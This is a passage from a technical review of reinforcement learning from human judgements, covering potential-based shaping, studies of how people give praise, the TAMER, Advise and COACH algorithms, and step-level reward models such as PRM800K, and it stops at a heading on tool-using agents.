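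Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the task, any other change to the rewards except rescaling can make a worse policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by characterising every transformation that preserves the optimal policies in a given task.

Potential-based shaping is harder to apply to human judgements than to a programmer's rewards, for two reasons. First, shaping can speed up learning towards a goal that some other reward defines, but it can't define the goal. In the example, charging and pacing would tie without the separate reward at the charger, so a learner that maximises its return would have no reason to prefer charging. Second, a yes gives the direction of a change but not its size. If a learner makes five small advances and then slides all the way back to where it began, it receives five yeses and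 one no. Counted as +1 and −1, these add up to +4, so the learner can keep gaining reward by repeating the circuit.

Judgements that mean "better than usual" avoid circuits in another way. Suppose the robot goes up from the start with probability p and otherwise left. The advantage of going up is 0.112 × (1 − p), which is 0.056 when p is a half, 0.011 when p is 0.9, and zero once the robot always goes up. More generally, the advantages of a policy's own actions average to zero, so a learner that keeps following the same policy can expect no net praise. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this to prove that, when the feedback equals the advantage, an algorithm that also credits feedback to earlier actions still converges.

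### What people do with praise

Whether these properties help depends on what raters mean, and an early study suggested that they mean several things at once. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could use the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1 at any time, and could attach a reward to a particular object. All but one succeeded.

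Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with it, so these rewards only make sense as suggestions about what to do next. None of the three readings covers this, because each treats a yes as a comment on something that has already happened. The learning algorithm could not interpret the rewards as suggestions either, so it treated them as rewards for the current situation. Many people stopped rewarding particular objects once they noticed that it made no difference.

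On average, 69.8 per cent of each person's rewards were positive. The bias was already present in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still mostly making mistakes, so it was not just a response to good performance. Some people said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement.

#### The same step after different histories

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, directly tested whether feedback depends on the learner's current policy. Their participants, recruited online, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider that ran from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats). The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, bad dogs walked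 straight across the green squares, alright dogs took a safe detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe route.

In the third round, every dog took the detour. If people judged only whether a step was right, they should all have given the same feedback on the first step of the detour.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
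| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

"Better than usual" predicts this change of sign, since the detour is an improvement only for a dog that used to trample the green squares. MacGlashan and colleagues based a learning algorithm, COACH, on this reading. The other results fit less well. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet people punished it at least as much as a good dog that had got worse. They may have considered the step simply wrong, or lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving. Feedback on the formerly bad dogs also varied widely, so not everyone rewarded their progress.

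#### Praise as a message

Psychologists have asked a related question about whether parents and pet owners intend rewards as incentives or as messages. A sticker given to a child for using the toilet might be an incentive to do it again for more stickers, or it might tell the child that using the toilet is correct. Someone who intends rewards as incentives should avoid creating loops of behaviour that earn a net reward each time they are repeated, whereas someone who intends them as messages needn't worry about such loops.

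Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used this difference to find out which people do. In their task, a virtual dog had to follow a path along two sides of a nine-square grid to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single steps, each by a different dog, on a scale from −1 (a shock) to 1 (treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

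Thirty-six of the 39 people created at least one profitable loop. On average, a dog could earn 1.20 by following the path almost to the house, returning through the garden and starting again. Thirty-five people said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing, so most weren't assuming that dogs would avoid such a loop.

The feedback also showed what people were judging. Fifteen people rewarded right actions and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step that kept the dog on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. They were judging whether the dog's state was acceptable, not whether it was closer to the goal. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when asked what the dog should learn, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the pattern. An earlier analysis of the same data, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues,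 2015), found only one person whose feedback would have suited a dog that maximises rewards.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues then let people teach dogs that actually learned from the feedback. They ran three versions with 180 people each, and in one version a four-year-old boy replaced the dog. Some learners treated feedback as reward to maximise, and others treated it as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but people were much better at teaching the second kind to finish the task. The reward-maximising learners often paced along the path, collecting praise. People did not respond by praising those learners less for correct intermediate steps.

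#### Where the findings conflict

This persistence does not necessarily contradict Knox and Stone, whose raters punished more when the learner was far-sighted, because the two studies measured different things. Knox and Stone compared total reward with total punishment, and a robot that goes round in circles makes more wrong moves to punish. Ho and colleagues compared feedback on the same correct steps, which is a better test of whether people change their strategy.

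The studies also differ on whether people reward more than they punish. Ho and colleagues' participants used reward and punishment about equally, with average feedback of −0.03 in the first experiment. They had to respond to every step, and the researchers had chosen the steps to cover the whole grid, including all the mistakes. Sophie's teachers and Knox and Stone's raters could choose when to respond. The positive bias may therefore come partly from which actions people choose to comment on.

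It is also unclear whether praise fades as a learner improves. Sophie's teachers gave more frequent feedback as training went on, apparently because they saw that it worked. In a further experiment by Ho and colleagues, 41 people trained a dog programmed to improve and then perform perfectly for seven days in a row. Their praise for correct steps shrank, but it still averaged 0.43 on the day after that run. People's feedback therefore lies somewhere between an advantage, which would have fallen to zero, and a pure judgement of right and wrong, which would not have fallen at all.

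A strict yes-or-no button would hide the strength of praise, so weak praise for a trained dog and strong praise for a beginner would both register as a yes. Fading praise would be visible only if raters could stay silent, and it would then be unclear what silence meant. A learner could still get a yes and later a no for the same step, as in the change of sign that MacGlashan and colleagues found. Asking a narrower question, such as "Was that the best move?", might reduce the ambiguity, but instructions alone may not be enough. Thomaz and colleagues told Sophie's teachers that their messages were feedback, and most of them still used some as advice.

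## Learning from a judgement on each action

An algorithm can only learn from a yes if it has a fixed interpretation of what the yes means. Between 2008 and 2017, researchers built three algorithms for judgements on single actions, each with a different interpretation. TAMER treats a judgement as a score for the action and learns to predict that score. Advise treats it as evidence about whether the action was right. COACH treats it as an estimate of the advantage, so a yes means "better than usual".

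### TAMER: predicting the judgement

*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) proposed a learner that predicts how the rater would judge each available action and takes the one it expects the rater to judge best. The rater's judgements are its only reward, so whatever the rater approves counts as correct behaviour.

Let h be +1 for a yes, −1 for a no and 0 for silence. In its simplest form, the learner keeps a prediction Ĥ(s, a) for every action in every state and repeats three steps:

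1. It takes the action with the highest prediction in its current state.
2. If the rater stays silent, it changes nothing, because the rater may have looked away or be satisfied.
3. If the rater answers, it moves the prediction for that action part of the way towards the answer:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

The step size α sets how far the prediction moves. Suppose α is 0.5 and the robot on the grid starts with every prediction at 0. It pushes right into the wall, gets a no, and lowers its prediction for "right" to −0.5. The other three directions are still at 0, so it tries one of them next. When it goes up and gets a yes, the prediction for "up" rises to 0.5, and the robot chooses it on every later visit. The robot never needs to act at random, because each no leads it to try a different action. But it may never try a good action that the rater doesn't know about, since the rater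 will have approved something else.

The same board rarely comes up twice in Tetris, so a table of predictions would be of little use. Knox and Stone instead described each placement of a piece by how it changed certain features of the board, and made the prediction a weighted sum of those changes. Adjusting the weights after a no lowers the predictions for similar placements as well as for the one judged.

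TAMER uses only the next judgement to choose an action. Knox and Stone justified this by assuming that the rater already accounts for the action's long-term effects. The robot's first step up earns no reward until it reaches the charger five moves later, but a rater who can see the route approves the step at once. Adding up future judgements would count those long-term effects twice. It would also risk the learner repeating a loop of actions to collect praise, a problem that Knox and Stone studied later.

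The rater alone therefore has to account for each action's later effects. If the rater says yes only when the robot reaches the charger, TAMER learns what to do only in the last square before it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* confirmed this on a ten-by-ten grid, where TAMER did badly when a program gave it the task's immediate rewards as feedback.

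#### Which action did the rater mean?

People also need time to press a button, and a fast learner will have taken another action by then. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore divided each judgement among recent actions according to how likely the rater was to have meant each one. For a simulated car that acted about every 0.15 seconds, they assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

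| Action began | Share of the judgement |
|---|---|
| 0.15 seconds before the button press | 0 |
| 0.30 seconds before | 0.25 |
| 0.45 seconds before | 0.375 |
| 0.60 seconds before | 0.375 |

The most recent action gets no weight, because nobody could have reacted to it yet. TAMER then combines the features of the other three actions in these proportions, makes one prediction for the mixture and corrects that prediction as before.

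#### How well it worked

In the 2009 experiments, nine people trained programs to play Tetris, using one key for reward and another for punishment. On each person's third run, after two practice runs, the programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. The closest comparable method cleared 5 lines by that point and needed about 120 games to reach 50. A genetic algorithm, which breeds successive generations of programs, eventually cleared 586,103 lines a game, but it learned nothing in its first 500 games. Most of the people stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further.

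The same pattern appeared, though less strongly, with the car, which had to rock its way out of a valley. Nineteen people trained it for 20 attempts at a time. On average, their learners beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five attempts, then the algorithm caught up. Learners with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the algorithm. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

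#### Praise that makes behaviour worse

TAMER can unlearn a behaviour because the rater praised it too weakly. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure repeatedly on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. They also taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that the program added together. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it only once for this, it drove forward.

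For example, suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. If staying then receives a single reward of 1, with α at 0.6, its prediction falls to 2.6, which is below the prediction for driving.

A button that always sends the same +1 would prevent this failure in a learner with a separate prediction for every action, because every yes would have the same target. Learners that generalise between situations can still forget, since a correction in one situation changes their predictions in others.

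Warnell and colleagues introduced such a learner, Deep TAMER, in 2017. It replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, which lets it learn from images of a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) points out that Deep TAMER did well on an arcade game, but that Warnell and colleagues did not report how many judgements this took. When Arumugam and colleagues trained their own version in Minecraft, it sometimes forgot what it had learned and never recovered.

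### Advise: counting judgements as evidence

TAMER treats each judgement as correct, whereas Advise, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013), allows for mistakes. Advise assumes that the rater knows whether an action is right, but that each answer reaches the learner correctly with probability C.

Suppose the rater has said yes to an action k times and no m times. The probability of getting those answers in that order is

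Cᵏ(1 − C)ᵐ if the action is right, and

(1 − C)ᵏCᵐ if it is wrong.

If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone judged it, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right. The result depends only on the surplus of yeses over noes, d = k − m:

P = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

If C is 0.8, one yes gives P = 0.8 and one no gives P = 0.2. A surplus of three yeses gives P = 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985, whether it comes from three yeses and no noes or from ten yeses and seven noes. If C is 0.5, the rater is guessing, and P stays at 0.5 however many judgements arrive.

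#### Combining the evidence with experience

Advise also needs an ordinary reward, such as points in a game, from which the learner estimates which actions are best. Griffith and colleagues used an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible Q-values for each action. It repeatedly draws one value from each range, and the fraction of draws in which an action has the highest value gives the probability that the action is best. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the rater's judgements and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

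Suppose the robot is choosing between up and left, and exactly one of them is correct. Its own experience gives probabilities of 0.2 for up and 0.8 for left. The rater's three yeses to "up" alone give 0.985 for up and 0.015 for left.

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own estimate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| From the judgements | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.94 | 0.06 |

This result depends heavily on the assumption that only one action is right, which turns each yes to "up" into a no to "left". Without that assumption, the judgements would not change the probability of 0.5 for "left", and the robot would go up only 33 per cent of the time. Griffith and colleagues made this assumption in their experiments, and gave any equally good alternatives a small penalty to make it true.

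#### Tests with a simulated rater

Their experiments used small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the human rater. They compared Advise with three methods that first convert a judgement into a number of points. When the program judged every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, on a scale where 0 matches the same learner without a rater and 1 is the maximum. The best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16.

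When half the actions were judged and 80 per cent of the judgements were correct, Advise led on Frogger, 0.22 to 0.09, but trailed on Pac-Man, 0.13 to 0.25. One of the rival methods added the points to the game's own reward, which could trap the learner in loops, such as Pac-Man moving back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

Advise has one number to set, C, the assumed accuracy of the judgements, while the other methods needed several that depended on the game. On a larger Frogger board with 33,360 states, those methods were almost useless with the settings chosen for the small board, but Advise still helped. Advise was also fairly robust to a wrong C. When the true accuracy was 0.8, assuming 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, while assuming 1.0 sped up learning. Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence could still lead to a worse final policy, especially when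 judgements are rare.

#### The reviewers' objections

Griffith and colleagues presented Advise as a way to use judgements without converting them into rewards or values. In a review that the NIPS conference published with *Policy Shaping*, one reviewer objected that counting yeses and noes does convert them into values. Griffith and colleagues replied that the counts only help to estimate a probability and never mix with the values inside the reinforcement learning algorithm.

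The reviewer's arithmetic is right, because multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms. If only one action is right, each extra yes adds ln(C / (1 − C)), or 1.39 for C = 0.8, to that action's total. Many learners turn Q-values into probabilities by taking exponentials, and for them multiplying the probabilities is equivalent to adding a bonus to the Q-value when they choose an action.

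The bonus never enters the stored Q-values, so the learner doesn't seek out squares for the sake of future praise. The rater's accuracy determines the size of the bonus, so there is no need to tune it.

Another reviewer asked about raters who change their standard on purpose. An animal trainer might reward a rat for approaching a chain, later only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Advise keeps the early yeses in its count, so it takes ten noes to cancel ten of them. Griffith and colleagues answered that the judgements only guide exploration and that the ordinary reward eventually determines the behaviour, but this does not help in tasks where nobody can write such a reward.

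The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it every time. With C = 0.8, ten mistaken yeses in a row lead the learner to calculate a probability of less than one in a million that the action is wrong.

#### People outperform the simulated rater

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested Advise with 26 people in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). The volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers set C to 0.7 and allowed several actions in a state to be correct. They then trained learners on each person's judgements and averaged the scores over 1,000 games. Every learner eventually mastered the game, so the average mainly reflects how quickly each one learned.

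| Source of judgements | One board | Another board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated rater | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people did no worse than the simulated rater. The program accepted only moves that belonged to one winning strategy, while people accepted moves from several good ones. The result is stronger evidence that a narrow standard is harmful than that people judge accurately.

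About 30 per cent of the time, people gave no judgement. Counting this silence as a yes improved learning, even when people had been told that silence would mean "could be better". This may not hold elsewhere, because the recorded actions were better than random ones, and marking all of them as good worked better than marking all of them as bad.

#### When no state comes up twice

Advise keeps a count for each action in each state, which doesn't work for a robot arm whose joints never return to exactly the same angles. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the counts with a neural network that estimates y, the probability that an action is right. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the rater's answers, with mistakes included:

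P(yes) = yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

With C = 0.75, even an action that is certainly right gets a yes only 75 per cent of the time, so a single no doesn't have to overturn the network's confident estimate.

Wei and colleagues compared this method, Deep Policy Shaping, with DQN-TAMER on a simulated arm that had to reach a target. DQN-TAMER combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a network that predicts feedback, as in Deep TAMER. A program supplied the judgements, and Deep Policy Shaping was given their accuracy. The table gives the total reward during training relative to a learner without feedback, first with each method's best settings and then averaged over 100 random settings.

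| Correct judgements | Deep Policy Shaping, best | DQN-TAMER, best | Deep Policy Shaping, average | DQN-TAMER, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +35% | +25% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +15% | +1% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | +6% | +11% | −2% | −6% |

The averages matter more when people give the feedback, because few people would train a robot repeatedly just to find good settings. Only two averages differ significantly from the results of the learner without feedback: the 16 per cent gain with perfect judgements, and DQN-TAMER's 6 per cent loss when 40 per cent of judgements were wrong.

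### COACH: a judgement in place of the advantage

TAMER and Advise both assume that the correct judgement of an action doesn't change as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues had found that people approve an action if the learner used to do worse, and punish the same action if the learner used to do better. They designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for raters who judge this way.

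COACH modifies a standard family of algorithms called *actor-critic* methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, which is an estimate of its advantage. COACH removes the critic and uses the rater's judgement f instead:

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that define the policy, and π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. ∇log π(a|s) is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. A yes moves θ in that direction, a no moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged.

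Suppose the robot stores one number for "up" and one for "left", and the difference between them sets the probability of each action. If α is 1 and the robot goes up half the time, a yes to "up" raises the probability of going up from 0.50 to 0.73. If the probability is already 0.90, the same yes raises it only to about 0.92. Continuing to praise a habit therefore changes the robot's behaviour little, and the robot doesn't unlearn the habit if the praise becomes weaker, because even faint praise raises the action's probability.

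MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy converges to a local optimum, a point where no small change improves it, if the average feedback for an action equals its Q-value minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. The advantage meets this condition, and so does the advantage plus a constant. A rater who is equally generous about every action therefore does no harm on average.

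A plain yes or no does not meet the condition, because it gives only the sign of the advantage. The update also gives every judgement equal weight, though later variants filter out suspect ones.

#### Delays, traces and a TurtleBot

The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one. COACH applied each judgement to the action from six steps (0.198 seconds) earlier, to allow for reaction time. It also applied the judgement to actions before that one, using an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions that fades by a factor λ at each step.

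The trainer used a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action one second before the judged one got about a fifth as much credit. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action a minute earlier still got 83 per cent as much, and the trainer could use the button to reward a long sequence of behaviour.

In the main test, from 2017, the TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH in less than two minutes each, including the time to check them. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following a ball, but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. In one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and rewarded the whole journey with +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and used feedback that suited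 it, so the test is weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

#### Deep COACH

COACH can get stuck once the policy gives one action a probability close to 1. If the robot goes left with probability 0.999, a no changes its numbers by only a thousandth of α, so the robot almost always keeps going left. Arumugam and colleagues saw this when they trained COACH on images from Minecraft. Sometimes it repeated a single action, and no amount of feedback could change that.

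Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH, accepts only +1, −1 or silence. It adds a bonus for keeping the probabilities of different actions close together, so that a few judgements can change which action is most likely. The learner always takes the most likely action, which lets the rater see the effect of each judgement.

To learn more from each judgement, Deep COACH stores it with up to ten of the steps that led to it and trains on these stored sequences repeatedly. Because the policy keeps changing, the algorithm weights each stored action by how likely the current policy is to take it, relative to how likely the original policy was. Before people start training the agent, part of the network learns to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images of the game, so that it can represent each image compactly.

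Two of the researchers trained Deep COACH on two tasks, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room clockwise. Each took fewer than 100 judgements and 10 to 15 minutes. Most early judgements were noes, and the trainers gave fewer as the learner improved. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed many more judgements before its behaviour visibly changed. On patrol it often stopped, and it sometimes turned left and right in a loop because it spread successive judgements over overlapping stretches of time. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were just three to five runs per task and the trainers had built one of the competing systems.

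### What the convergence results guarantee

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* shows that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy when future rewards should count for less. COACH's updates give the tenth step of an attempt the same weight as the first, as if the discount factor γ were 1. In the paper's example, going left is worth about 4 at first and 14 in total, while going right is worth 10 immediately. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH learns to go left whatever γ is.

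The corrected version, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps taken so far in the attempt. It also credits each judgement to every earlier action in the attempt, without reducing the credit for older ones. The paper proves convergence for three kinds of consistent feedback: the task's immediate reward, a strict right-or-wrong judgement (1 or 0), and the advantage.

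For immediate rewards and advantages, the proofs show only that the policy converges to a local optimum or a *saddle point*, where the slope is flat but some changes would still improve the policy. The proof for right-or-wrong judgements assumes that E-COACH gets close to the policy that collects the most yeses, which the other two proofs don't establish.

That proof also sums yeses over endless steps, and its conclusion can fail when a task ends at the goal. E-COACH credits later judgements to earlier actions, so it treats judgements as rewards to accumulate. The robot can then again collect more praise by pacing up and down than by going to the charger, a loop that advantage feedback does not create.

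E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback in the paper's test on the ten-by-ten grid. A program gave the feedback without error, so the test illustrates the proofs but does not show how well E-COACH would learn from human raters.

### Reusing old judgements

Feedback that depends on the current policy goes out of date as the policy changes. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021) therefore went back to treating a yes as "right action", so that a learner could keep and reuse judgements. They train the learner to reduce an *advantage loss*, which measures how far its Q-values conflict with a judgement.

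- After a yes, the penalty is the highest Q-value in the state minus the Q-value of the approved action. It is zero if the approved action already ranks first.
- After a no, there is a penalty only if the rejected action ranks first. Training then pushes its Q-value down until it is below the runner-up by a set margin.

Suppose the robot's Q-values are 0.5 for left, 0.4 for up and 0.1 for right, and the margin is 0.05. A yes to "up" gives a penalty of 0.1. A no to "left" gives a penalty of 0.5 − (0.4 − 0.05), or 0.15. A no to "right" gives no penalty, because the Q-value for left is already higher by more than the margin. The judgements act directly on the Q-values, so the learner doesn't need a separate model of the rater.

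The method suits a rater whose standard doesn't change. If the rater approves the detour at first to encourage a beginner but later rejects it, the stored yeses still raise the detour's ranking while the new noes lower it.

Guan and colleagues tested the loss with people on the driving game Enduro, where it supplemented the game's own reward. In 30 minutes, trainers gave an average of 2,405 yes-or-no judgements. In a second condition, they also marked which objects on the screen mattered, such as nearby cars, and gave 2,026 judgements with these explanations. The explanations made the learner clearly better with the same amount of human time and nearly 400 fewer judgements, although each condition had only three runs.

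### Saying which way to improve

Some recent robot learning replaces yes-or-no judgements with *relative feedback*, such as "more to the left". This is easier to give than a correction because the person doesn't have to name the right action, but the robot still learns where to look for a better one. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict which way a person would adjust an action. The robot proposes an action, then repeatedly shifts it as the network suggests until the suggested changes become very small. During training, it does this in every second attempt and explores on its own in the others.

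They tested this on simulated billiards and on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 pieces of relative feedback cut the training time by about a third, and yes-or-no feedback needed five times as many judgements for the same gain. In navigation, 350 to 500 pieces of relative feedback were enough, and yes-or-no feedback needed almost ten times as many. Demonstrations needed only 50 to 100 labels in navigation, perhaps because heading straight for the goal usually works and is easy to copy.

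Programs supplied the feedback in these comparisons, so the results measure how much information each format carries but not how reliably people would give it. The researchers also trained a navigation policy with human feedback and ran it on a real robot. Relative feedback requires actions that vary along a scale, such as the direction of a shot, and has no obvious equivalent for choices between unrelated options.

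## Labelling the steps of reasoning and of longer tasks

If people judge only the finished solution, the learner can find out that something went wrong but not where. If they judge each step, researchers can train a *process reward model*, which predicts how a rater would judge each step of an attempt. An *outcome reward model* predicts only whether the whole attempt succeeded. TAMER also predicts judgements of single actions, but people who label steps usually work from recorded attempts, so they can reread a step before answering and there is no doubt about which step they mean.

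### Sound steps and useful steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) introduced PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 step labels that researchers still use. The labels cover 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote to 12,000 competition mathematics problems. Raters knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. They had three labels:

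- A step is *neutral* if it is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check.
- It is *positive* if it meets all those conditions and also moves towards the solution.
- Any other step is *negative*.

One of the problems asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Suppose a solution lets x be the numerator and has reached 5x = 2(3x − 7). The instructions would treat three possible next steps differently.

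| Next step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 14 | Positive | Correct, and closer to finding x |
| 10x = 4(3x − 7) | Neutral | Correct, but no closer |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | Negative | 2 × 7 is 14, not 7 |

A rater who could only answer whether a step advanced the goal would say no both to a harmless step that made no progress and to an error. The learner would then get the same signal for both.

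The raters worked in two phases. In the first, the model proposed several versions of each step and the rater labelled them all. If every version was negative, the rater could write a better one. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Some solutions got stuck in endless neutral steps, which were reasonable but made very little progress. Others kept producing negative steps that the rater had to fix. This phase supplied only about 5 per cent of the labels.

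In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and the rater stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions with a wrong final answer but a high rating from their current reward model, and they retrained that reward model between rounds. Of these solutions, 13 per cent ended correctly, compared with 85 per cent in the first phase. Even so, 74 per cent of the labelled steps were correct.

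### From step labels to a score

The process reward model is a language model trained to predict, at the end of each step, how likely each of the three labels is. To choose between finished solutions, Lightman and colleagues tried scoring each one by either the product or the minimum of its steps' probabilities of being correct. If every step has a 0.95 chance of being correct, the product is 0.60 for a ten-step solution and 0.36 for a twenty-step one, while the minimum is 0.95 for both. The product therefore slightly favours short solutions.

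The researchers also had to decide whether to count a neutral step as positive or negative. For each of 500 test problems, the model picked the solution it scored highest out of 1,860, and the researchers checked that solution's final answer.

| | Product of steps | Lowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The differences are small, and the best setting does not distinguish useful steps from merely correct ones. Knowing that every step was correct was enough for choosing among finished solutions. Progress should matter more while a learner is still writing, since it could otherwise keep adding correct but useless steps, as happened in some first-phase solutions.

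### Step labels against final answers

Lightman and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model on whether each solution's final answer was correct, which a program can check. On 234 questions from recent American science and mathematics exams, each with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9 per cent of the time and the outcome reward model 63.8 per cent. Choosing the most common answer was correct 61.3 per cent of the time.

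The two models had learned from different solutions, so this was not a controlled comparison. The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while most of the process model's solutions were convincing but wrong. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models that all learned from the same solutions. Having people relabel everything would have been too expensive, so the large process reward model labelled the solutions instead. Training on its step labels worked better than training on its labels for whole solutions, and both worked better than training on final answers. Part of the problem with using final answers is that it marks as correct any solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

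The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so for a correct solution they gave no more information than a single yes-or-no judgement of the whole solution. For a wrong solution, they also identified the first mistake, which can add as much as 3.3 bits of information if the solution has ten steps.

Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that the two kinds of training led to similar results on primary-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to that study's smaller number of step labels, and their results are consistent with this explanation. Neither of their experiments used reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. The experiments show that step labels help a reward model select good solutions, which is easier than rewarding a learner that adapts to the reward model.

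### Are a fifth of the labels wrong?

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of PRM800K at around 80 per cent, citing only a discussion on GitHub. This is probably the share of whole solutions with correct labels rather than the share of correct step labels, because the paper compares it with an estimate for its own data that counts whole solutions.

The share of PRM800K solutions with at least one wrong label can be much larger than the share of labels that are wrong, because each solution has about 11 labels. If errors were independent, an error rate of only 2 per cent per step would leave about 80 per cent of solutions with entirely correct labels. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since steps differ in difficulty and raters in care, so the true rate could be higher or lower. It is plausible that a fifth of solutions contain a labelling error, because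 raters qualified for the second phase by matching the researchers' judgements at least 75 per cent of the time on 30 test questions. There is no good evidence that a fifth of the individual labels are wrong.

### Progress as a change in the chance of success

PRM800K leaves it to the rater to decide whether a correct step is useful. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, replaced that decision with a measurement. They define the progress of a step as the change in the chance of eventual success when a second policy, different from the learner's, takes over and finishes the attempt:

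progress = P(success after the step) − P(success before the step)

Suppose a second model finishes the fraction problem 100 times from 5x = 2(3x − 7) and gets the right answer 60 times. It then finishes the problem another 100 times from each of the three possible next steps.

| Next step | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 10x = 4(3x − 7) | 0.60 | 0 |
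| 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.05 | −0.55 |

Here the results match the three labels, but progress and correctness do not always coincide. A correct step lowers the chance of success if it puts the equation in a form that the second model often mishandles, and an unjustified guess that happens to be right raises it.

The second policy also has to be good enough to benefit from a good step but not so good that it can rescue any bad one. A very strong policy would notice the error in the last row and start again, so its chance of success would be close to 1 after any step. A very weak one would nearly always fail. In both cases, every step would seem to make no progress.

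This kind of progress is the step's advantage under the second policy, with no discounting. If that policy stays fixed, the correct judgement of a step does not change as the learner improves, unlike in COACH. As with potential-based shaping, the changes in value add up to the difference between the last value and the first, so a learner can't collect more reward by going in circles. This no longer holds if the learner receives only a yes or a no for each change, because the size of the change is lost.

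Measuring progress this way takes a lot of computation. With 100 completions from each point, the +0.20 in the example has a standard error of about 0.06. With 16 completions, the standard error would be about 0.16, and the useful step would be hard to distinguish from the useless one.

### Labelling agents that use tools

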